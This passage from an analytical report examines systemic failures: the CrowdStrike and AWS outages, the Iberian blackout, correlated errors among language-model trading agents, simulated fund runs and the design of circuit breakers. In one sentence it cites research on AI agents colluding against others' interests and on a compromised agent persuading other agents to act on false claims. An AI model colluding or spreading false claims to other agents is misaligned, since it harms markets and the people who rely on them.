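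Logical dependence covers the remaining links, many of which run through markets. A jump in fuel futures can lead a haulier to cancel its least profitable trips, although no pipe or cable connects the exchange to the lorry. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, attribute logical dependencies to human decisions. When a program makes the decision instead, the link works the same way, but the effect can follow much faster.

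A one-way dependence can pass a failure on, but the failure can return only if the first system also depends on the second, directly or through other systems. Gillette, Fisher and colleagues, in *Analyzing Water/Wastewater Infrastructure Interdependencies*, also describe "escalating" failures, in which trouble in one system makes a separate failure in another harder to repair. Their example is a broken water pipe that takes longer to fix because the repair crew can't reach it.

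Failures spread between sectors before cloud computing existed. The review *Network resilience* (2020) reports that the 1998 failure of one telecommunications satellite, Galaxy 4, knocked out most pagers and disrupted financial and emergency systems.

### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

CrowdStrike's software watches computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent a faulty file of new detection patterns to its customers' Windows machines, and it withdrew the file 78 minutes later. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the fault affected only machines that ran a recent version of the software and received the file during those 78 minutes.

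CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch between the 21 pieces of information a new type of pattern could check and the 20 that the program on each computer supplied. This did no harm for more than four months, because every pattern accepted any value in the 21st place and the program never had to read it. One of the patterns sent on 19 July required a specific value there, so the program tried to read an item that did not exist. Because the program ran in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too. Testing did not catch the error because all 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st place, and the tool that checked new patterns assumed all 21 items would be present.

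CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but neither protection applied to the pattern files. The patterns were separate from the product's machine-learning models, so this was not a failure of AI.

Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) points out that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many were in organisations that provide essential services. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024) lists aviation, emergency services, finance, healthcare and retail among the industries disrupted. It also notes a separate outage of Microsoft's cloud the day before, so CrowdStrike may not have caused every problem reported that week.

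The effects lasted much longer than the 78 minutes. Services gradually returned later that Friday, but companies then faced backlogs and cancelled flights, according to Lincoln Daily News' *US congressional panel calls on CrowdStrike CEO to testify on outage*. By 29 July, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows installations online was back to about 99% of its level before the update.

Finance and aviation also differed in how much the outage harmed customers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, found minimal consumer harm among the firms it oversees, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes insights on operational resilience after CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and National Technology News' *Financial firms warned to prepare for tech outages after CrowdStrike chaos* reports that Delta sued CrowdStrike over costs it put at more than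 $500 million. Aviation's tighter coupling probably explains part of the difference. Many payments can go through a few hours late without affecting others, whereas a cancelled flight leaves an aircraft and its crew in the wrong city.

The computer crashes were a common-cause failure, but the later disruption at airlines was at least partly a cascade within each airline's schedule.

### Amazon's cloud, October 2025

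Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Its outage of 19–20 October 2025 began with a conflict between two copies of the same program, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia*.

Many other AWS services rely on DynamoDB, a database service. Computers look up its address in the domain name system (DNS). One AWS program regularly drew up new lists of addresses for DynamoDB, and a second program put the latest list into use. AWS ran three independent copies of the second program so that the system would keep working if one failed.

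That night one copy checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but was then unusually slow to install it. Meanwhile another copy installed a much newer list. The slow copy, relying on its outdated check, replaced that list with its old one. The other copy then deleted old lists as part of its normal clean-up, including the one now in use. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time DynamoDB's main address in the region went blank, and the automation could not repair it. Engineers restored the address by hand at 2:25 a.m.

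The recovery then caused a cascade. Another program managed AWS's physical servers and needed DynamoDB to check in with each one every few minutes. Without these checks, its leases, or permissions to manage the servers, gradually expired. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out before it could finish them. Suppose it could renew 100 leases a minute and each attempt timed out after five minutes. It could handle a queue of 500, but with 5,000 waiting, most attempts would time out before their turn and rejoin the queue.

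AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited new work and began restarting the machines that ran the program, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m., but a second backlog had formed in the system that gives new servers their network settings. Automatic health checks tested some servers before their settings arrived, marked working equipment as faulty and removed it from service. Engineers switched off part of this automation at 9:36 a.m. to bring the healthy equipment back.

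The outage ended at 2:20 p.m. after 14 and a half hours, although a few data clusters took until the next morning to recover. The original address fault accounted for less than a fifth of the outage. Servers already running stayed healthy throughout, so the effect on a customer depended on whether it needed the database, new servers or another affected service.

The outage was both a common-cause failure and a cascade. Losing the address disabled many services at once, and the backlogs then spread problems from one service to the next. It is less clear how far the outage affected finance, transport and logistics. Amazon Web Services describes the effects on its own services but not on its customers' businesses, while heise online's *AWS Outage* names Amazon's video and music streaming and the messaging app Signal. Some callers to businesses that used Amazon Connect, the company's call-centre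 service, heard busy tones or silence, so a bank or haulier that used it could have lost its phone lines.

### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity supply. Restoring it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no single root cause, but the collapse itself was a cascade of generators disconnecting because the voltage was too high.

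Reactive power moves back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. That morning, operators had calmed oscillations in the grid with measures that also raised the voltage. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Operators could also lower the voltage by connecting devices called shunt reactors, but they had to do this by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

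At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 megawatts in Granada disconnected. The grid lost another 727 megawatts in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts in several provinces a second after that. The disconnected generators also stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators tripped. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, all the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected.

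Spain and Portugal had an automatic defence that cuts off some customers when generation falls short. It activated but could not stop an overvoltage cascade. It may have worsened the overvoltage, because cutting off customers reduces the load on power lines, and lightly loaded lines push voltage up. The panel does not report this as a finding.

After the whole mainland lost power, electric trains, traffic signals and payment terminals could work only on backup power, such as batteries or generators. The panel noted "major repercussions for citizens and society", but its task was to explain the electrical failure, so its findings do not show how long each service was down.

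The blackout was a cascade within the grid and a common cause for everything that needed the grid.

### A hypothetical loop from prices to ports and back

In all three cases, a shared supplier could disable different sectors at once. A stronger claim is that trading, traffic and logistics programs could affect each other in a loop. The chain below is hypothetical. "Documented" means that investigators have traced the link in a real event, "modelled" means that it appears in a calculation or simulation, and "conjectured" means that it is only plausible. Each label applies to the exact link in this chain.

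| Hypothetical link | Time it takes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trading programs amplify a rise in the price of copper | Minutes | Documented for share-index futures and Treasuries; conjectured for copper |
| Manufacturers' ordering programs treat the rise as a sign of shortage and book extra shipments | A day to a week | Over-ordering is modelled; a futures price as its trigger is conjectured |
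| The extra ships arrive close together and congest a port | About three weeks, the assumed voyage | Conjectured |
| Trading programs treat the port delays as a loss of supply and push the price up again | Seconds to minutes after the data appear | Conjectured |

The crashes of 2010 and 2014 show that programs can move prices quickly. The bullwhip research, however, starts with a change in sales or supply, not in a futures price. A surge in cargo can congest a port, but it is conjecture that a price movement would cause a large enough surge. The last link, from congestion back to trading, is possible in principle, since the FMSB described a language model turning news into a trading signal. But the fast traders the AFM studied mainly used the order book.

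None of the market crashes or outages described so far completed this loop. That does not prove it has never happened, but the complete loop remains a conjecture. Darius and colleagues likewise used constructed scenarios, including one in which trading agents herd in a smart electricity grid, and described research on the systemic risks of interacting AI as just beginning. The National Infrastructure Commission's *Emergent failure in infrastructure systems* gives a general reason to take such loops seriously: each system pursues its own goals with limited information about the others.

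Spare capacity at the port would largely decide whether the disturbance grew. In the simplest queueing model, with one berth and ships arriving at random,

average time in port = unloading time / (1 − u),

where u is the share of the time that the berth is busy. Suppose a 10% price rise leads to 5% more shipments, and every 10% increase in time in port raises the price by 1%. At a berth that is busy 80% of the time, the extra ships raise u to 84%. If unloading takes a day, the average time in port rises from 5 days to 6.25, or by 25%, and the price goes up by another 2.5%. The loop gain is 0.25, so the disturbance dies out. At a berth that is busy 92% of the time, the same increase in shipments raises the average from 12.5 days to about 29, and the price by another 13.5%. The gain is now 1.35, so the disturbance grows.

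These numbers are illustrative, and the formula gives long-run averages that a brief surge would not reach. The second link could also work in the opposite direction, with higher copper prices leading manufacturers to buy less, which would counteract the price rise. Even then, a correction that arrives a month late can overshoot, as the navigation app did when it moved too many cars.

### Do slow links protect the system?

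The physical part of this chain offers two kinds of protection. A round takes about four weeks, so even with a gain of 1.35 the disturbance needs more than two months to double, which gives people time to cancel orders or divert ships. Slow programs also miss brief shocks. If a price falls by 5% for 20 minutes and then recovers, a program that checks it at one random moment each day has a 1.4% chance of detecting the fall. A program that averages the price over the day registers a change of only 0.07%.

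This is a strong objection to the idea that a flash crash could set off a runaway loop through ports and warehouses. The objection is weaker when the price change lasts long enough for programs that run daily or weekly to register it.

Stockpiles protect a system in a similar way, but only until they run out. Gillette and colleagues point out that a water plant with plenty of chlorine can keep running through a short transport disruption, while electric pumps stop as soon as the power fails. The length of an outage can therefore matter more than its cause. A data centre with enough diesel to run its generators for 48 hours can survive a 16-hour blackout without deliveries. In a four-day blackout it needs tankers, which may need fuel depots and payment systems that have also lost power. Dependencies that had no effect while the diesel lasted can then form a loop.

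Shared data can bypass the slow physical links. If a widely used data service wrongly reports that a port has closed, trading programs may buy copper while a shipping company's program raises its freight rates, within minutes and before any ship has changed course. That would be a common-cause failure, because both programs react to the same error. It would become a loop if each program also read the other's output. For example, a shipping company might set its rates partly from freight futures, while traders valued those futures partly from the company's rates. This loop is also a conjecture, but each round could take seconds because it would not depend on ships moving.

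A fault at a shared supplier can disrupt finance and transport at once, without a price or an order passing between them. CrowdStrike's update affected banks and airlines within 78 minutes. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike’s Update* (Cho and Humphreys, 2024) notes that disruptions may spread more widely when a few providers supply many organisations. Breeden wants financial authorities to treat simultaneous failures at several firms as more likely than they have until now.

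The evidence therefore supports dealing with shared suppliers before hypothetical loops. One precaution is for suppliers to release updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected machines first and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But when the update is a security fix, waiting leaves the other 99% exposed. Breeden also warns that finance, its technology suppliers, and energy and telecoms companies must install security fixes quickly, because attackers can study a published fix to find the weakness it repairs.

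## Do learning systems and language-model agents make cascades more likely?

Agents at many firms can also depend on the same language model. If it misreads a news story, they may all sell the same shares. Unlike a crashed computer, an agent that makes this mistake keeps working, so staff may not notice until prices move. Simulations from 2025 and 2026 partly support this concern, but in one of them automatic risk limits caused most of the market-wide selling, and using a wider range of models did not reduce it.

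### Why a shared mistake does not average out

Suppose 1,000 agents each sell by mistake on 1% of days. If their mistakes are independent, an average of 10 agents sell by mistake each day, and more than 18 do so on fewer than 1% of days. If the mistakes come from a model they all use, the average is still 10 a day, but all 1,000 sell by mistake on 1% of days and none do on the rest.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of days. When agents share a model, adding more agents can't reduce the expected shortfall below a certain level.

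The same reasoning applies when agents share only some of their errors. If each agent's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average error of N agents has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

If the correlation between agents is 0.5, averaging over ten of them reduces the variance from σ² to 0.55σ², and averaging over a million reduces it only to about 0.5σ², the same as averaging over two independent agents. In general, averaging over a large population reduces the variance about as much as averaging over 1/ρ independent agents, where ρ is the correlation.

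Dividing the agents into groups can contain a cascade, but it does not change this floor. Nagaraj and Lee therefore want to limit shared dependence on any single model before problems occur. They add that a widely shared model is an attractive target if an attacker gains more from each extra agent but needs no more resources to reach it. Their theorem proves that the floor exists, but its height depends on how often real models err together, which their illustrative numbers do not measure.

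Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often more than 350 language models make the same errors in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had guessed at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when from different companies. A firm that switches suppliers may therefore gain less independence than it expects. Answering test questions is very different from making trading decisions, though, and the models are now more than a year old.

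Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, cites two findings from finance. The first is that two leading models' measures of sentiment had a correlation of 0.78. This is weak evidence of shared error, because two accurate models should agree when the news is clear. The second, more worrying finding is that language models' forecasts extrapolated recent returns about three times as strongly as people's did. Agents that forecast this way would tend to buy after a rise and sell after a fall, which would strengthen a feedback loop.

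*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), which Darius and colleagues consider the closest study to their own, covers such errors among a wider set of risks. It distinguishes agents that fail to coordinate, come into conflict, or collude against everyone else's interests. Two of its seven risk factors are especially relevant to cascades. Network effects cover errors that pass from agent to agent and similar agents that fail together. Destabilising dynamics cover feedback loops such as the one in the 2010 crash. Nagaraj and Lee describe another route, in which a compromised agent persuades others to act on false claims. Cutting the technical links between groups would not contain the damage if it could still spread through messages. These works explain how failures could happen but offer little evidence of how often they will.

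### Thirty investors in one fund

In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested whether AI investors would cause a run on a fund. The simulated fund has 50 investors, each with one share worth 1. Thirty of them choose whether to redeem their share now, which means taking the money out, or to stay. The other 20 always stay. To pay out 1, the fund must sell 1.25 of assets, because quick sales fetch poor prices. The remaining assets later earn a return of 2θ, where θ is the strength of the investment on a scale from 0 to 1. If W other investors redeem, staying pays

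2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W).

When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 others do, so the best choice depends on what the others do. When θ is below 0.5, redeeming always pays more, and when θ is above 0.77, staying always does.

In one version, the investors were programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program estimated the payoffs from redeeming and from staying, and updated its estimates after every round. The programs trained for 500,000 rounds and experimented less and less. When the return was certain, all 30 redeemed if θ was below about 0.56 and stayed if it was higher.

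Anand and colleagues then made the return risky, so that the investment paid 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, instead of a certain 2θ. The average return was the same, so an investor who cares only about averages would behave as before. But the programs now redeemed together up to a θ of about 0.85, where staying would have paid better on average whatever the others did.

The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which bad experiences stop a learner from trying an option again. Suppose θ is 0.8 and a program correctly estimates that staying pays 1.6. Each default cuts the estimate by a tenth, so five in a row reduce it to 0.94, less than the 1 it gets for redeeming. The chance of five defaults in any given five rounds is about 1 in 3,000, but there are 500,000 rounds. Once the program has switched to redeeming, it rarely tries staying again, so it has little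 chance to correct its estimate. Slower learning only delayed the problem. Paying 0.75 in a default instead of nothing helped more, lowering the switching point by about 0.2.

Research has found that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high together, to their joint benefit. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* that the fund's programs instead coordinated on an outcome that harmed all of them.

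In the other version, 30 separate copies of the language model DeepSeek R1 received identical instructions, with the model's randomness setting at zero. Each copy made a single decision and did not learn from earlier rounds. All of them redeemed when θ was below 0.5, and all stayed when it was above 0.77. In between, the share that redeemed fell as θ rose. The risk of default made almost no difference. The copies calculated almost exactly how many redemptions would make staying a bad choice, but in their written reasoning they made different assumptions about what the others would do. For example, some expected everyone to stay, some assumed even odds, and some planned for the worst case. Tiny numerical variations between runs were enough to change which assumption the model made.

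A partial withdrawal is much less damaging than a full one. If all 30 redeem, the fund has to sell 37.5 of its 50 in assets, which leaves 0.63 for each of the 20 remaining shares. If only 15 redeem, 0.89 is left for each of the 35 remaining shares. But the fund's manager would find it hard to predict how many investors will leave, and therefore how much cash to hold.

This complicates the argument about monoculture, because copies of the same model acted differently on the same text, but only where the problem had no single right answer. When θ was below 0.5, they all redeemed. If a shared data error had given them a θ of 0.45 for a sound fund, they would probably all have redeemed from it.

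Giving each copy a slightly different private estimate of θ made the total more predictable. All 30 copies now assumed that each of the others would redeem if its estimate fell below some threshold. When the true value was 0.55 and estimates could be off by up to 0.05, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, depending on the estimate each had received. The Q-learning programs, by contrast, redeemed more often than theory predicts when estimates were that noisy.

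### Do language models follow the crowd?

Herding means setting aside one's own information to follow other investors. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic laboratory herding studies, using language models in place of people. The models relied mainly on their private information and made rational decisions more often than people did. According to Blockworks' *Thursday Links*, 61–97% of the models' decisions were rational, compared with 46–51% of people's.

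The models did herd when they were explicitly instructed to maximise profit and following the others was the better bet. Herding can be sensible for each investor, since ten earlier purchases may contain more information than one private tip, but it still leads everyone to trade in the same direction. The models also reproduced some human biases. In conference slides discussing *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Liu notes that the effect of AI on herding could have gone either way.

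Lee also co-wrote the proof about shared models, and the two results are compatible. The laboratory experiment gives each agent private information and tests whether the agent ignores it. But two agents that run on the same model and read the same false headline can make the same trade without observing each other, so a model that rarely herds can still lead many agents to make the same mistake.

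This matters most for ordinary investors, who may all ask the same few chatbots for advice. Economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, warned in July 2025 that AI-powered retail investing could contribute to herd behaviour and liquidity crises, according to Paperjam's *How GenAI could trigger the next financial crisis*.

### Automated advice for millions of clients

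Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated a market in which AI agents manage many clients' savings. Each agent forms a view of 20 large American shares, chooses a portfolio, checks it against automatic risk limits and trades. The agents follow rules and are not language models. Kohli set the correlation between their views using other researchers' measurements.

Half the agents have a volatility target, which sets the fraction of the planned shareholding that a client keeps:

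fraction kept = the smaller of 1 and (target volatility / current volatility).

If a client's volatility target is 15% and volatility rises from 15% to 30%, the agent sells half the shares, whatever it expects them to earn. Thirty percent of the agents also halve a client's holdings after a loss of more than 15%.

In September 2026 one provider accounted for 80.5% of chatbot use worldwide. Kohli calculates that, at this concentration, the views of any number of agents are equivalent to those of about two independent investors. Splitting the market among countless tiny providers would raise that number only to 3.5, because the providers' models resemble one another.

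Kohli measures the damage by the five-day price fall that the agents cause, taking the size that is exceeded only 1% of the time. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Kohli also simulated an older type of automated adviser that uses the same views but reviews each client only once a month. The continuously active agents caused falls 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as the older type did. At 5% of the market, the ratio was 1.82, but the margin of error was 0.79 either way, so the increase could be much smaller or larger.

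More model concentration did not make these falls larger. An agent that likes one share usually sells another to buy it, so shared views mostly move money between shares. Risk limits instead make agents sell many shares at once. The remedies that worked acted on the limits and on the speed of trading:

| Change to the simulated advice system | Change in the worst-case fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | +0.2% (margin of 5 points) |
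| Strong random variation in each agent's views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' daily trading once it passes a threshold | −35% |
| Different risk limits for different clients | −52% |
| The last three changes together | −63% |

Random variation in views backfired because it made agents trade far more. Varying the volatility rules cut the worst-case fall by 65% when every agent used such a rule. For loss rules, spreading the sales over several days worked better than varying the rules, which had little effect. The three changes together had no measurable average cost to clients, although some clients' limits would act later than others'.

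Kohli also replayed real market crises with agents added. When the agents managed 10% of the market, they deepened the 2020 fall of 39.7% by 8.6 percentage points. The combined remedies reduced the extra fall to 2.5 points, with a margin of error of 2.6. In the slower 2008 crisis, the agents made the lowest point slightly less severe because they had sold early and bought back before prices reached it.

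Kohli argues that these results qualify Nagaraj and Lee's call to reduce dependence on a single model, but another of Kohli's tests shows that this dependence still matters. Five days of false pessimism that reached only one provider's agents caused a fall of 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients and 0.19% if it served 10%. When the same falsehood reached every provider, the fall was 1.2–1.3% whether or not the market was concentrated. A wider choice of models therefore protects against a mistake peculiar to one of them, but not against a mistake they all make or selling caused by risk limits.

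The simulation can also be used to distinguish simultaneous selling from a true cascade. Feedback enlarges an initial price fall by a factor of 1/(1 − κ), called the liquidation multiplier, where κ is the loop gain. Kohli's estimate of κ reached only 0.06, even in a harsher version where every agent had risk limits and agents managed 20% of the market, so feedback added only about 6% to the initial fall. Most of the damage therefore came from agents reacting together to the same rise in volatility, which is closer to a common-cause failure than to a cascade. However, the model runs in daily steps, so it would miss a feedback loop that finishes within minutes.

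### Same model, same goal or same limit

These experiments suggest that agents can act together for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Agents that share a model may misread the same news. A firm can reduce that risk by checking important facts against a separate source and by using different models, as long as those models make different errors.

Agents with the same goal can all try to leave at once even if none of them makes a mistake. In the fund experiment, each investor wanted its own highest return, and those who left passed the cost of quick sales on to those who stayed. Replacing the language model with several different ones would not change that incentive, but changing the fund's rules would. If departing investors received 0.80 instead of 1, the fund would sell exactly 1 unit of assets for each share it redeemed, and staying would pay 2θ however many others left.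 Some real funds apply the same principle through swing pricing, which adjusts the share price so that those who trade bear the cost.

Shared risk limits can cause agents to sell at the same time even when they use different models and hold different views. This danger predates AI; Kohli notes that before the October 1987 crash, investors were managing $60–90 billion with formulas that sold shares when prices fell. AI agents could make such rules more common by bringing them to millions of small investors and applying them every day. Giving agents different limits reduces the risk without changing their models.

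These causes could easily combine in a real event. A false report might lead agents built on one model to sell, and the resulting volatility could trigger the risk limits of agents built on every other model, causing them to sell too. An authority that counted only model providers would miss this second wave of sales.

### How well do simulated agents represent real ones?

None of these simulations reproduces a trading system in use. Anand and colleagues call Q-learning widely used in algorithmic trading, but the AFM found no reinforcement learning at the four firms it studied in 2022. A trading firm would also normally put independent limits on a learned program, and the simulated investors had no such limits. The hot stove effect is still a risk for any system that learns from its own results and seldom retries an option that once went badly.

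The language-model investors received the exact formula for their returns and chose once, without seeing what the others did. A real agent would have to estimate those returns from incomplete news and could change its mind as money left the fund. The results also depended on small changes in wording. Fewer copies chose the equivalent of redeeming when Anand and colleagues presented the same problem without mentioning a fund or money. Percentages from one prompt and one 2025 model therefore poorly predict how today's models would behave in a real crisis.

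Kohli's simulated market resembles the real one in some respects. Without agents, its volatility is 19.5% a year, compared with 18.9% in the historical data. Because this comparison excludes the agents, it supports only the model of the market. Concentration also did not enlarge market-wide falls when Kohli assumed that prices move in proportion to the size of trades. But this finding depends on views that mainly favour one share over another. If many clients asked the same chatbot whether to sell everything, a shared view could cause market-wide selling, as false pessimism did in Kohli's test.

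The beer game comes closer to a real cascade because its language-model agents reacted to one another's orders each week. The game provides direct evidence that such agents can amplify each other's errors, though only in a simple setting. Neither the fund experiment nor Kohli's simulation lets language models respond to each other's trades as prices move.

The case that AI agents make many firms or investors more likely to act at once is therefore stronger than the case that they make cascades more likely. ESMA's survey found only about 14 AI agents running without a person in the loop, so there is little real trading to study. Kohli proposes that advice platforms add up their agents' trades and share only the totals, which would reveal joint selling without exposing any client. In 240 simulated markets, an index based on such totals explained 56% of the variation in later worst-case falls,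 while provider concentration explained none. No one knows whether the index would work as well in a real market, because agents do not yet manage enough money to test it.

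## Do trading halts calm a falling market or speed its fall?

When many programs sell at once, an exchange can stop them all without knowing why they are selling. US exchanges adopted the first circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones share index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. A halt seems to help most when buyers are willing but have not had time to act, as in May 2010. A halt can make a fall worse if investors rush to sell before it begins, or if only part of the market stops.

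### How the main designs work

| Design | What sets it off | How long trading stops | How trading restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | 15 minutes at 7% and 13%; the rest of the day at 20% | An auction in each share |
| US price band on a single share | The price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band, usually 5% or 10% either side of its average over the past five minutes | At least five minutes | An auction on the share's main exchange |
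| Short futures pause | The price moves a set number of ticks within a set, very short time | Usually seconds | Trading resumes once the likely opening price is within a widened range |
| European volatility auction | The next trade would be too far from the last trade or the last auction price | Usually a few minutes | The auction sets the new price |

If the S&P 500 closed at 6,000 yesterday, a fall to 5,580, 5,220 or 4,800 today triggers a market-wide trading halt. The first two halts can each happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m., according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which US exchanges wrote with advice from large trading firms.

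A single-share band moves with the price, so it limits the speed of a fall but not its size. Suppose a share loses 1% every minute. Its five-minute average stays about 2.5% above the current price, so the share never reaches the edge of a 5% band, but after half an hour it has lost 26%. The market-wide halt depends on the size of the fall and not its speed, so a 7% fall has the same effect whether it takes four minutes or five hours.

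CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, uses several rules together. Its *Velocity Logic* describes a short pause during which traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. If the exchange's system calculates that the market would reopen at a price still outside the widened range, the pause continues for another interval, up to a maximum number of rounds. Overnight, when US share markets are closed, S&P 500 futures also pause for two minutes if they move more than 3.5% within an hour, and they cannot trade more than 7% from that afternoon's reference price, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

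European exchanges mostly halt trading in individual shares, and each exchange sets its own limits. Many end the auction at a random moment so that traders cannot wait until the last instant to place or withdraw an order.

Most of these designs restart trading with an auction, because an auction removes the advantage of being first. Suppose sellers want to sell 600 shares at any price. One buyer will take 300 at £9.50, and another, who needs two minutes to decide, will take 500 at £9.30. In continuous trading, the sellers fill the first buyer's order at once and may then have to sell the other 300 at £8. An auction collects all the orders first and chooses the price at which the most shares can trade, which here is £9.30 for all 600.

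### The five-second pause of May 2010

The best-known example of a halt that seemed to work is the pause in E-mini trading on 6 May 2010, triggered by a CME safeguard called Stop Logic. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level, and each such sale can push the price down to the level of the next. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), Stop Logic paused trading before a chain of these sales could happen, when the latest trade would have set off enough stop-loss orders to move the price by more than six index points, about half a percent at the time.

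According to the regulators' final report, as quoted in Mother Jones, selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five-second pause, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. The pause probably helped by interrupting feedback. Fast traders could no longer pass contracts to one another, and programs that responded to new prices had none to respond to. Slower buyers could add orders without faster programs immediately filling them.

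Suppose buyers were adding orders for 600 contracts a second and sellers were filling them as they arrived, so that the order book stayed at the roughly 1,100 contracts it held just before the pause. Five seconds without trading would have added 3,000. Even if sellers had entered orders for 1,500 during the pause, the book would have reopened with buy orders for 2,600 contracts, more than twice its earlier depth.

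*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares some price falls to bank runs, in that investors sell because they expect others to sell. A halt might help by giving these investors time to find out whether anything is wrong.

But one successful pause is weak evidence that halts calm a falling market. E-minis had become cheap relative to the shares in the index, so buyers might have returned within seconds anyway. CME's safeguard had also triggered several times in autumn 2008, in conditions the CFTC and SEC considered similar, but the agencies did not compare what happened after each pause.

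There was no market-wide halt in share trading that day. The rule then required a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell by about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered a halt after 2:30 p.m., and the large sale of E-minis started at 2:32. About 14% of shares and funds fell by 10% or more from their 2:40 p.m. price, and some traded at one cent. The reforms that followed introduced the single-share bands and the present 7% threshold.

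### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016, after a turbulent year for its share markets. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index reached both thresholds. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in an early draft of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, note that the index reached the second threshold only seven minutes after trading reopened. On 7 January the index triggered both halts again, and the trading day lasted half an hour, including the first halt. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

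The thresholds were so close together that a market that reopened 5% down had to fall only another 2.1% to close for the day, which gave anyone who wanted to sell good reason to hurry. Under the US rule, a market that reopens 7% down has to fall another 6.5% to reach the next threshold, which halts trading for just 15 minutes.

US exchanges had made much the same mistake. On 27 October 1997, a 350-point (4.5%) fall in the Dow halted trading at 2:36 p.m. for half an hour. When trading resumed, the index lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, triggering a second halt that closed the market for the day. The MWCB Working Group reports a consensus afterwards that the thresholds had been too low, and a belief that the short distance between them and the threat of an early close may have added to the selling. The Dow had fallen by at least 4.5% on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges raised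 the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30% in April 1998.

Wang, Kim and colleagues later studied the two Chinese days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* and found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. But investors were also selling in response to weak factory data on 4 January and a lower official exchange rate on 7 January. Prices would probably have fallen on both days without a circuit breaker, though perhaps not as quickly.

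### Why an approaching halt can speed up a fall

Traders have long suspected that a halt threshold pulls prices toward it, which is known as the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen even in a market that otherwise works smoothly.

The model has two groups of investors who disagree about how much a share will eventually pay. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares, and they constantly adjust their borrowing as news arrives. Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by wealth. If the optimists value a share at $105 and hold 80% of the wealth, and the pessimists value it at $95, the price is about $103.

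Now suppose trading will stop for the rest of the day if the price falls to a certain level. An optimist who still owes money when the market closes can't sell if more bad news arrives, and could lose everything. Optimists therefore have to repay their loans before the close by selling shares to the pessimists. The pessimists will buy the extra shares only at their own valuation, so the price must fall to $95 by the time trading stops. The halt, rather than news about the company, causes this drop of almost 8%.

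The optimists know this in advance, so they start selling earlier. Each piece of bad news then lowers the price both by making the share worth less and by bringing the halt closer, which leads the optimists to sell more. The price therefore becomes more volatile as it approaches the threshold, which makes a halt more likely.

A simple formula shows how much volatility matters. If a price moves randomly with no trend, then

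P(falling by d within time t) = 2 × Φ(−d / (σ√t)),

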